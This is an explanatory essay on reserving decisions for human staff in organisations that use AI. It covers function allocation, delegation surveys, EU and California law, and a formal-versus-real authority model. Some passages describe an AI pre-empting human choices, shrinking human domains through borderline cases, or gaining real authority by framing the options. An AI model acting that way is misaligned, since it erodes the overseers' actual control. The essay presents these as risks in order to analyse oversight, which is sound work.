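# Reserving Decisions for Humans in Human-AI Systems: Authority, Efficiency and Well-Being

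## What does it mean to reserve decisions for humans?

Reserving decisions for humans means that an organisation sorts its decisions by subject, gives some subjects to people and leaves the rest to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Within the subjects that people keep, a person's choice stands even if the AI would have chosen better. Engineers and psychologists have long studied how to split a job between a human operator and a machine, which they call function allocation. Reservation is part of this tradition, but most of that research compares how well people and machines perform a task, while reservation concerns who has the right to decide.

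People also use phrases like "human in charge" for several looser arrangements, in which a person takes advice from the AI, reviews its proposals, or receives only the cases it handles badly. These arrangements give people different amounts of control, and a finding about one may not hold for another, so the definition has to be fairly strict.

### Three features of a reserved decision

A decision is reserved for humans when it falls in a domain fixed in advance, a human makes it, and a rule forbids the AI to override or pre-empt the human's choice. Suppose a small staff runs a town library jointly with an AI system. The AI orders stock and draws up staff rosters without asking anyone, but the library reserves two kinds of decision for the staff: planning the events programme and settling disputes with members (over a lost book, say, or a ban from the reading room).

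A decision domain is a class of decisions that people define by subject before any particular case comes up. "Disputes with members" is a domain, but "disputes that the AI finds difficult" is not, because nobody can tell which disputes it covers until the AI has looked at them. Some cases will fall on the boundary between domains however carefully the staff define them. A novelist's visit is an event, for example, but ordering forty copies of her novel is a stock decision. The library therefore needs a person to decide which domain such cases belong to. If the AI decided, it could shrink the human domains one borderline case at a time without ever overruling anybody. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, makes the general point that changing a rule about who may authorise what is itself an action that somebody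 must have the authority to take.

Reserving a decision for a human means that she can choose any available option, including ones the AI never listed. A veto over the AI's programme would give her less power than this. Other people may still constrain her. The council sets her budget, fire regulations cap her audiences, and the head librarian may reverse her decisions. Reservation restrains the AI and leaves the ordinary human chain of command unchanged.

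Overriding is easy to recognise, as when the events librarian books a folk band and the AI cancels the booking. Pre-emption happens before she chooses. If the AI pays a puppet theatre a non-refundable deposit, it has settled part of the events programme, whatever she decides afterwards. The AI can also pre-empt her through decisions within its own remit. If it rosters nobody on Thursday evenings because they are quiet, she cannot hold events then. A rule against pre-emption therefore has to cover rosters too, at least enough that the AI leaves room for events or asks first, so reserving decisions about events also restricts how the AI does its own work.

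### How reservation differs from advice, review and deferral

The table sets out four ways in which the library could handle its events programme.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who can overrule | What happens on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The events librarian | Other people with authority over her, never the AI | Her choice stands and the AI plans its own work around it |
| AI advice | The events librarian, with the AI's recommendation in front of her | Other people with authority over her | Her choice stands, for as long as the library keeps the AI in an advisory role |
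| Human review | The AI drafts or decides | The events librarian, by correcting or rejecting the draft | Her correction stands if she makes one; otherwise the AI's version goes ahead |
| Case-by-case deferral | Whichever of the two the system predicts will do better on that case | Nobody, as a matter of routine | The prediction has already settled whose judgment counts |

AI advice resembles reservation in that the person has the last word, but it differs in two ways. First, an advisory arrangement carries no commitment about the future. The library could start accepting recommendations automatically next month without breaking any rule. Second, a person who receives advice starts from the system's conclusion. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers who mean to support a decision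 often automate it by accident. The system analyses the case and makes a recommendation, and the person then works backwards to see whether it makes sense. This short conceptual paper reports no experiment, but its distinction between supporting and automating a decision is useful because it shows how many kinds of help don't involve a recommendation. An AI can lay out evidence for and against each option without favouring any, or ask the person questions about her own reasoning.

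Reserving a decision for humans is compatible with all of these, and with AI recommendations. The library may reserve its events programme and still let the AI suggest one. An experiment in which people receive AI advice and keep the final say therefore provides some evidence about reserved decisions, provided that participants were free to choose otherwise. It provides weaker evidence about people who decide without a recommendation.

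Human review reverses the default, so the AI's version takes effect unless a person intervenes. That person's influence depends on whether they notice a problem and have the time and standing to act on it. Zheng and colleagues describe a working example in AutoResearchClaw, a system in which AI agents run a research project in stages. By their account, the agents may advance by themselves, but at designated checkpoints a human researcher controls whether the work proceeds. The researcher can stop the work but did not choose its direction. A reviewer under pressure can also slide into rubber-stamping, approving a proposal without forming an independent judgment of it.

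Case-by-case deferral is arguably the most efficient approach. A dispute over a late fee might go to the AI because it has a good record on late fees, while one over a ban goes to the staff. A related, older idea is dynamic allocation, in which a task can pass between person and machine as conditions change. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote the engineer William Rouse, who says the idea arose when designers asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably. From the standpoint of reservation, the problem with deferral is that the human share of decisions shrinks with every gain in the AI's predicted performance, possibly to nothing, without anyone deciding that it should. Reservation keeps the boundary where it is until people move it, even as the AI improves.

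Everything in the table concerns formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and it may lie with whoever has the information or frames the options. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a model of organisations on this distinction. A librarian who always picks from three programmes that the AI has prepared holds the formal authority, but the AI has much of the real authority.

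### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The modern study of function allocation starts with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan for the United States Air Navigation Development Board, which was designing a new control system and wanted to know what the people in it should do. The plan described four possible systems. The first was fully automatic, and the second was automatic with people monitoring it. In the third, semi-automatic machinery did most of the work and people routinely performed certain critical functions. In the fourth, people kept most of the critical tasks, with better displays and computers to help them.

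To choose among these, the psychologists compared people with machines. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, forcefully and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. These eleven statements became known as the Fitts list. Taken literally, they imply that each function should go to whichever performs it better.

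The system with human "critical functions" looks much like reservation, but it would give those functions to people because people were better at them, and that can change. Fitts and colleagues warned that they could not foresee what later machines would do. They listed pattern perception as a human strength, but a phone can now recognise its owner's face. A library that followed the list would hand its events programme to the AI once the AI planned better events.

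De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list against sixty years of criticism. They read it as a theory that explains which functions people have already automated, and they deny that it was ever meant as a manual for engineers. In their view, the list captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people hand a function over when machines perform it better. If they are right, reserving a decision for humans is a deliberate exception to what organisations do by default, and it is likely to face steady pressure. De Winter and Dodou also concede that the list omits a lot, including job satisfaction, motivation and social values.

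The 1951 report showed a little more concern for the operator than its list did. It recommended that human tasks be active and intrinsically interesting, but for the sake of efficiency, because bored people perform badly. It also judged people to be poor monitors of automatic equipment, since long stretches of inactivity make them inattentive and sometimes send them to sleep. It concluded that machines should generally monitor people. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, wrote in his foreword that he expected readers to dispute this. The claim is based on tasks with long idle periods. Reading an AI's draft programme is not such a task, so the claim supports only limited doubt about human review.

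Sheridan and Verplank (1978) then dropped the assumption that each function must go wholly to the human or the computer. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator might hand the computer a short job, such as taking a nut off a bolt, and take back control if something went wrong. This is neither manual work nor full automation, and they arranged the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job up to the point of carrying it out. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and performs it if the human approves; one level higher, it performs the action unless the human stops it in time. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and also decides whether to tell anyone.

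In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) described the older approach as binary, with each task assigned to either the human or the machine. They explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved in what the system was doing. Here too, human involvement was mainly a means to better performance, since they hoped involved operators would understand the situation better and cope better when the automation failed.

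A single scale gives a whole task one level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the library's events programme, the AI collects last year's attendance figures and may analyse them, the librarian selects the events, and the AI books the room and sends out the notices. Automation is high in the first and last stages and absent from selection. In this model, reserving a domain means keeping the selection stage human for every decision on that subject.

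### From "how much" to "whose"

A level of automation describes how much is automated, which can miss what matters about an arrangement. Suppose we gave the whole library a single score. People decide everything in two domains and the AI decides everything in the other two, so the score would land somewhere in the middle. A second library, where the AI drafts every decision in all four domains and a tired member of staff signs them, might get the same score. Yet the staff of the two libraries have very different jobs, and we can only distinguish the two arrangements by asking which decisions belong to whom.

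Some designers began early on to sort by kind of decision. *Automation in the Cockpit* (1984), a paper on aircraft design, crossed three types of goal (mission, functional and task) with three ways of pursuing them (pilot only, computer only, or a blend). This produces a grid rather than a single scale, so a designer can choose separately for each type of goal. The paper's own approach was to blend pilot and computer on the mission goals, but a designer who wanted to reserve those goals for humans could have chosen "pilot only" in the same grid.

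The framework of Zheng and colleagues goes further by recording, for each activity, who performs the work and who has authority over the decisions that follow from it. It also splits that authority by action, so that one participant may propose, another approve, and another stop or redirect. An AI critic, for instance, may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. Similarly, the library's AI can do nearly all the work of running an event while the librarian alone decides whether it takes place.

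*Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) presents a scheme built from a literature review and interviews with nine researchers. It defines agency as who is in control and who has responsibility for the decisions, and it deliberately does not give humans and AI systems different attributes based on their type. That is sensible for describing many systems in one vocabulary. Reserving a decision, however, deliberately treats them differently, by assigning the decision to a person because she is a person (or a member of staff, or a citizen of the town). Anyone who cares only about the quality of the programme will find this arbitrary, at least until somebody shows that holding the decision is worth something to that person or to others.

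Another, more basic objection is that nobody should divide up the work at all. The researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, urged developers to abandon the question of who does what. They argued that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, and that giving one part of a job to a computer changes the parts that remain. The first argument does little to weaken the case for reservation, which makes no claim about who is better. The second is harder to answer. A librarian who used to draw up the rosters knew which colleague was good with small children and who could work a projector. Once the AI has taken over the rosters, she still makes the decisions about events but may know less when she plans them.

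So a list of reserved domains settles little by itself. Does the librarian really decide, or has the AI in effect made the choice by the time it reaches her? How much does reserving these decisions make them worse, take up time, and disrupt the work the library left to the AI? Are the people who make these decisions, or the people who live with them, better off as a result?

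## How do people decide which decisions to reserve?

The library reserved decisions about its events programme and disputes with members for people, and left stock and rosters to the AI. Another library might divide the same four domains differently for good reasons. Researchers and lawmakers mostly appeal to five criteria: who decides better, how easily people can undo an error, whether the question concerns values or facts, who must answer for the result, and whether people find the activity worth doing. All five are sensible, but any of them can lead to a poor choice in some cases.

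### Five criteria and where they mislead

Most people start with who decides better. If a library's members borrow more of the books an AI orders than of those the staff order, they benefit when the staff leave the ordering to it. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a framework for giving AI different roles in different tasks, drawing on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Where people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by about half a standard deviation. Where the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by a similar amount. The experiments tested combined human and AI judgment rather than reserved decisions, but they suggest that quality is a poor reason to keep people involved in tasks the AI does better.

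This criterion misleads when nobody has settled what "better" means. Suppose the AI's events draw forty people and the librarian's draw twenty-five. The AI did better on attendance, but the librarian may have been trying to attract teenagers or give a local choir its first audience. Who decides better can also vary within a domain. Afroogh and colleagues cite work by Dai and Singh on medical care, which concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients, give a second opinion on high-risk ones, and be left out for some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest.

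People are also more willing to hand over a decision if a mistake is easy to reverse. For example, a library can return unwanted novels more easily than it can win back a member it wrongly banned. Afroogh and colleagues place easily reversible tasks in their lowest risk class. They argue that a person may be worth having in high-risk work even if the AI is better on average, because the person may catch a rare but very harmful error.

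Irreversible decisions need care, but reserving them for a human is not always safer. If an automatic system can shut off leaking gas before the caretaker finds the valve, reserving that decision for the caretaker would be dangerous. Where the AI is the better decider, human mistakes do the least harm when people can undo them. Reserving decisions for humans is therefore least harmful when the decisions are reversible, yet the irreversibility criterion would give those decisions to the AI. Small reversible decisions can also add up to a loss that is hard to reverse. The AI might withdraw little-read local histories one at a time, and the staff could correct any single withdrawal, but eventually the library could have no local history section and find that most of the books are out of print.

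Some questions have no correct answer that an AI could be better at finding. Records of past cases would help predict whether a library member who shouted at staff will do it again, but whether he should lose the only warm room where he can sit all day is a question of values. The argument for reserving that decision is that the townspeople, or staff who answer to them, should decide what their library tolerates.

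Most decisions involve both facts and value judgments. Somebody has to choose how many good loan applicants a bank will refuse in order to avoid one bad one, even though estimating whether an applicant will repay looks purely factual. If the bank hands the estimate to an AI with a built-in cut-off, it hands over that value judgment too. Calling a decision a matter of values can also mislead. Staff who describe every ban that way may be excusing their own inconsistency, and a member who is banned for something another member got away with has a fair complaint.

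Another reason to reserve a decision is that it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for a choice she had no power over. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Doctors received suggestions from the AI but made the final decisions themselves, while bank staff had to explain loan refusals that an automated underwriting system had issued. Lee and colleagues call the bank staff's situation "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to the AI. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers chose the three fields because they expected them to differ.

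Instead of giving the decision back to the worker, the bank could take responsibility for its system's refusals and give customers someone to complain to who can change the result. An organisation may also reserve a decision for the bad reason that it wants a person to blame when a recommendation she had ten seconds to read turns out badly.

Finally, people may reserve an activity because they value doing it themselves. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children, although an AI could do it, because they care more about closeness than convenience. This criterion is a poor guide when other people bear the consequences. A librarian may love choosing the library's stock but choose it badly, leaving members with a poor selection. The criterion also gives no reason to reserve unpleasant decisions for humans. Hardly anyone enjoys telling a member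 that he is banned, but the member may feel entitled to hear it from a person who has weighed his case.

### When the criteria conflict

Here is how the library's four domains might look to its staff.

| Domain | Who decides better? | Can the library undo an error? | Values or facts? | Who answers for it? | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock orders | The AI | Usually | Mostly facts about demand | The head librarian | To a few of the staff |
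| Staff rosters | The AI | Yes, until the week begins | Mostly facts, plus fairness over bad shifts | The head librarian | No |
| Events programme | Depends on the aim | A dull evening soon passes | Mostly values | The events librarian | Yes |
| Disputes with members | The AI for consistency, staff for circumstances | Only in part | Both | Whoever is on the desk | No |

The library reserved both the events programme and disputes for its staff. It kept the events programme because staff find the work worth doing and the choice of events expresses what the library is for. It kept disputes because a ban is hard to undo and somebody has to face the member. If it had considered only reversibility, or only whether staff value the activity, it would have given one of the two to the AI.

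The columns measure different things, so adding them up would not show whether to reserve a decision. The gap in quality between the human's decisions and the AI's shows how much is lost by reserving the decision, and reversibility shows how much worse that loss could get. The other three criteria give reasons to accept the loss. If those reasons are strong enough, a decision can be worth reserving even when the gap is large.

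Afroogh and colleagues try to resolve such conflicts with a grid that assigns tasks by risk and complexity, though people's preferences can override it. For example, the AI does simple, low-risk tasks, while a person leads on complex, high-risk ones and the AI criticises. They see no justification for leaving AI out entirely, because that would waste a useful resource. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples of the bedtime story and the patients for whom Dai and Singh would leave AI out. They also want the division of tasks to shift as people grow used to the AI, which a fixed boundary would prevent.

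### Who should draw the line?

In most workplaces, the employer decides by default which decisions to reserve for people, because it buys the AI system and sets it up. The employer also pays for slow or poor decisions, so it has good reason to count those costs, but less reason to count what workers lose. As Lee and colleagues point out, the person who works with an AI may not have chosen how much autonomy it has, and may not benefit from it.

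Workers know which parts of a job take judgment and which only look as if they do. But they also have a motive to protect their jobs by saying a human should make a decision, whether or not that helps anyone else. The people affected by the decision don't have this motive, but they may disagree with each other. For example, one banned member might want a person who listens, while another might prefer a system that treats everyone alike. An organisation could let each person choose, but someone who urgently needs a loan has little choice if they must tick the consent box to apply.

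A legislature can protect people without bargaining power, and it can bind every employer, so that none loses business to a rival by keeping people in charge. But legislators have little direct contact with the work. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required human review when automated tools fire or discipline workers. He called it "overly broad" and objected that it burdened firms using even the most harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier version would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and independent contractors as well as employees.

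The new law also lets unions bargain for something different from its default rules. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the law does not apply to workers whose collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it, provided that the agreement sets out their pay and conditions and protects them from algorithmic management.

Who should decide which decisions to reserve arguably depends on the reason for reserving them. If a library leaves its events programme to the staff because they find the work worth doing, the staff are the best judges of that, and the employer can say what it would cost. But whether a banned member deserves a human hearing is a question for the town or the law, because the staff are poorly placed to decide it.

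### What people say they want

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan made an early attempt to find out which tasks people would delegate to AI. They proposed that four factors matter: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They assembled 100 tasks, from house cleaning to medical diagnosis, and collected about 1,000 responses from American crowd workers, half about doing the task oneself and half about asking somebody else to do it. Respondents could choose no AI at all, a human lead with AI help, an AI lead with human help, or full automation.

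When Lubars and Tan averaged the answers for each of the 100 tasks, none of the averages favoured full automation. The most popular choice was for the human to lead and the AI to help. Trust in the AI had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, and people were less willing when a task required social skills or creativity. Motivation and risk, which overlap with several of the five criteria, showed no significant correlation after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Respondents also disagreed widely about the same task. The survey collected only about ten answers per task, and respondents had the AI of 2019 in mind, so it offers little evidence of what people would delegate now. Its lasting contribution was to study what people want from AI separately from what AI can do.

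For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) put that question to 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. Workers rated only tasks they knew. Before rating, they talked about their work in a recorded interview and considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks, at least two per task.

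Both groups rated tasks on a five-point Human Agency Scale, where 1 means the AI handles the task alone, 3 is an equal partnership, and 5 means the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they wanted less. An equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mainly chose 5.

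These workers were open to automating many of their tasks. Shao and colleagues asked how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, and the average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media the figure was 17.1%, and several of those workers said they would take help with organising their work but not with creating it. Across all tasks, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks they feared losing their jobs over (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, so enjoyment explains only a small part of what people want to keep.

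The 47.5% figure should be read cautiously as evidence about reserved decisions. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration with the AI would be "needed to complete this task effectively". The answers are closer to predictions about what works than to wishes, so some of the disagreement may be about how capable AI is. The scale also measures involvement rather than authority. A worker who checks and corrects an AI all day could score 5 without having the final say over anything. Many of the tasks also combine several decisions. In one, credit analysts study financial statements "to determine the degree of risk" in a loan, and an analyst might happily let AI study the statements but still want to make the final judgment about risk.

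In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of survey beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey described 45 uses of AI agents, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person judged one randomly chosen use from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgments. As in the previous survey, the main question was how much of the task people would want the AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

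| Area of life | Average automation wanted (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household management | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace support | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages are fairly close together, except in mental health, but people disagree a lot within areas. In personal finance, people gave the AI the entire task in 17.0% of answers and nothing in 18.7%. They gave it nothing in 31.8% of answers about mental health, compared with 10.4% for travel. An organisation that reserved a whole area for humans because of its average would therefore overrule many of the people in it.

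Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how much they would worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the activity. People who worried more wanted less automation, even after the researchers adjusted for trust, expected savings, the area of life and other factors. The effect was small. Each extra point of worry went with a fall of 0.077 points in the automation people wanted, while each extra point of trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.473. This is some evidence that people keep activities because they value doing them, but the effect of trust was about six times as large, and trust may well grow as AI improves.

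People who wanted at least some automation then described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. In about 190 (8.8%) of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, people explicitly kept some form of human control, such as review, approval, override, or the final decision. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority at the important points.

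A share of 8.8% is weak support for "often", but it doesn't show that few people care about authority. Nobody asked respondents about it, and people who assume an agent will check before spending their money have no reason to say so. The percentage also counts answers rather than people, excludes everyone who wanted no AI in that task, and combines review with the final decision. We can't tell from the survey how many people would want to reserve a decision if offered the choice.

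Stated preferences have other limits. The people in Wheeler and colleagues' survey were imagining agents rather than using them, and most already liked AI. They sacrificed nothing by asking for more human involvement, so their answers don't show what they would give up to keep a decision. A person may also ask for authority and then find it a burden, or gladly hand over a task and later miss it. The surveys also mostly asked people about tasks they would do or delegate themselves, so they reveal little about what other people affected by the decisions want, such as members banned from a library.

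### Where the law draws the line

Several laws and one diplomatic statement identify decisions that machines may not make alone. They differ in whether a human must make the decision or only review a machine's output.

The best-known legal rule reserving decisions for humans is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of credit typically does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

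Article 22 therefore requires human review rather than a human decision. A bank can let a system recommend a refusal and have an employee consider it. If an exception applies, the bank can automate the refusal and involve a person only when the customer asks. The employee must have some real influence, because otherwise the rule would be trivial to evade. The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article, partly to make clear that firms may use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

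The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, including those who are genuinely self-employed. Under Article 10, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Of these legal rules, this is the closest to reservation. It defines the reserved decisions by subject, and it applies however accurate the platform's software is. On its plain wording it also rules out some pre-emption, since automatically locking a rider's account until a human reviews his case would itself be a suspension. The directive still allows the software to recommend suspending him. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and those national laws will place the duty on platforms.

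California's SB 947 covers a similar subject but requires less. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other information such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

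California's No Robo Bosses Act requires human review, but despite its popular name it does not reserve the decision for a human. The reviewer looks for support for a conclusion the system has already reached, rather than deciding whether to dismiss someone, and this leaves room for rubber-stamping. The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a word the statute does not define, as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. An employer that gives the system slightly less weight has no such duty. In a dispute, though, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely on it primarily or that it followed the rules. Another new California law, AB 1979, seems closer to reserving decisions for humans. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed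 professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This most naturally means that a human must make the decision, not just approve a machine's launch order, but neither government defined "control". The statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it includes no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't specify how much AI either country may use in its early-warning systems or in advising a leader who has only minutes to decide. The argument for human control is that a nuclear launch cannot be undone and that a human must answer for the result. There are too few past cases to compare how well humans and AI would make this decision.

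## What makes the human's authority genuine?

A rule can give a person the right to decide, but it can't ensure that her judgment settles the outcome. The economists Aghion and Tirole modelled this gap between formal and real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Their model is about bosses and subordinates, but it applies to the library with few changes. The model also helps identify what a person needs to control a decision that is formally hers.

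### How an adviser comes to decide

In the model, a principal (the boss) chooses one of several projects or does nothing. An agent (the subordinate) can advise her. At the start neither can tell the projects apart, and some are so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*.

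If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails and the agent succeeds, he proposes the one he likes best. She accepts it, because his favourite is worth something to her on average and a blind pick is not. If both fail, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Principal: *U* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *G*(*E*)

Agent: *V* = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

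Here *B* is what the principal gains from her favourite project, and *b* is what the agent gains from his. On average, the principal gets a share α of *B* from the agent's favourite, and the agent gets a share β of *b* from hers. Both shares lie between 0 and 1 and are higher the more the two people's interests agree. *G*(*E*) and *g*(*e*) are the costs of effort, which rise more and more steeply as each person tries to become certain.

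The principal always has formal authority because she can overrule the agent. But she has real authority only when she knows what the projects are worth, which happens with probability *E*. The agent has real authority when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

How hard will she try to find out? If the agent knows nothing, learning is worth *B* to her, since otherwise nothing would happen. If he does know, she could have had α*B* by accepting his proposal, so learning adds only (1 − α)*B*. Weighting these by the agent's chance of knowing gives (1 − α*e*)*B*. She stops when a little more effort, whose cost is *G*′(*E*), would cost more than that:

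(1 − α*e*)*B* = *G*′(*E*)

If the adviser knows more (a higher *e*) or shares more of her aims (a higher α), the left side gets smaller. She then has less reason to find out for herself, so she makes less effort and has less real authority.

In this example, the events librarian is the principal and an AI is the agent. The AI can read every visitor survey and every performer's website overnight, so it learns about the options with almost no effort and *e* is close to 1. Suppose the best programme is worth 100 points to the librarian, the agent's favourite is worth 75 to her on average (so α is 0.75), and her effort takes 62.5*E*² points off her payoff. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the model behaves.

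| Who helps the librarian | How often she knows the options | How often the helper decides | How often nothing happens | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | Never | 20% | 40.0 |
| A human assistant who learns the options half the time | 50% | 25% | 25% | 53.1 |
| An AI that always learns them | 20% | 80% | Never | 77.5 |

Her formal authority is the same in every row. With the AI's help, she loses most of her real authority but is better off by her own standards, so the loss needn't be a mistake or a sign of laziness. If all she cares about is having a good programme, she is right to accept most of what the AI proposes.

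It matters if holding the decision has value in itself, or if she is wrong about how closely the AI shares her aims. Suppose she believes α is 0.95 when it is 0.5. She then learns the options only 4% of the time, and her payoff is about 52 when it could have been 60. Because she rarely examines the options, she may not discover her mistake for years.

The model also gives a reason for keeping formal authority that applies to an AI but not to a human assistant. A human assistant who expects to be overruled stops researching the options, so a boss sometimes gains by letting him decide. An AI that does the research regardless doesn't need that incentive. The librarian would get 75 points if she gave the AI the decision outright, compared with 77.5 if she kept the right to overrule it. The gain is small because she rarely overrules it.

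### Where the analogy is weak

Aghion and Tirole's agent wants something for himself, whereas an AI may have no stake in the events programme. We can still read α as the overlap between what the librarian wants and what the AI tends to recommend, but the AI's vendor largely determines that tendency. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation handing judgment to an AI whose limits the vendor has already set. The organisation can rewrite its instructions to the AI but can't redo the training.

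Park models those limits as a maximum distance that instructions can move a system from its usual recommendation. The distance is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Moving a system to an even split takes a distance of 0.51 if it favours one option 90% of the time, and 1.61 if it favours that option 99% of the time. Park also compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which developers steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The tests used written scenarios, not real organisations, and the vendor presumably intended some of this rigidity. Even so, if a library asks its AI for a bolder programme, the AI may only reword the one it already recommended.

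In the model, people also learn either everything or nothing, but the librarian and the AI will each know some of the relevant facts. The AI has ten years of attendance figures, and the librarian knows that the choir's conductor has fallen out with the caretaker.

The most important difference is that Aghion and Tirole's principal knows she is uninformed when she accepts the agent's proposal. A librarian who has read a fluent argument for a folk festival may believe she has weighed the options herself, although she has only read the case for one of them.

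### Six conditions

When the AI always knows the options, the librarian's chance of knowing them is what she gains by choosing for herself instead of accepting the AI's proposal, divided by how steeply the cost of learning rises. In the example, that is 25 points divided by 125, or 20%. To find the conditions for genuine authority, we can ask what would lower this chance or make what she learns useless.

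The human needs enough time and competence, because both affect how hard it is for her to learn. If learning becomes twice as hard, her real authority falls from 20% to 10%. Time may be scarcer than competence when people supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, estimated that even its non-technical employees would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced in a day. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues argue in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that this volume forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to hand the review to more AI.

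She also needs a say in which options she chooses from. Suppose the AI shows her three programmes, the best of which is worth 80 points to her. Studying them carefully then gains her only 5 points over accepting its suggestion, and she will know the options 4% of the time. A right to add options is little use if she never has time to look for any, so she should be able to ask what the AI considered and rejected.

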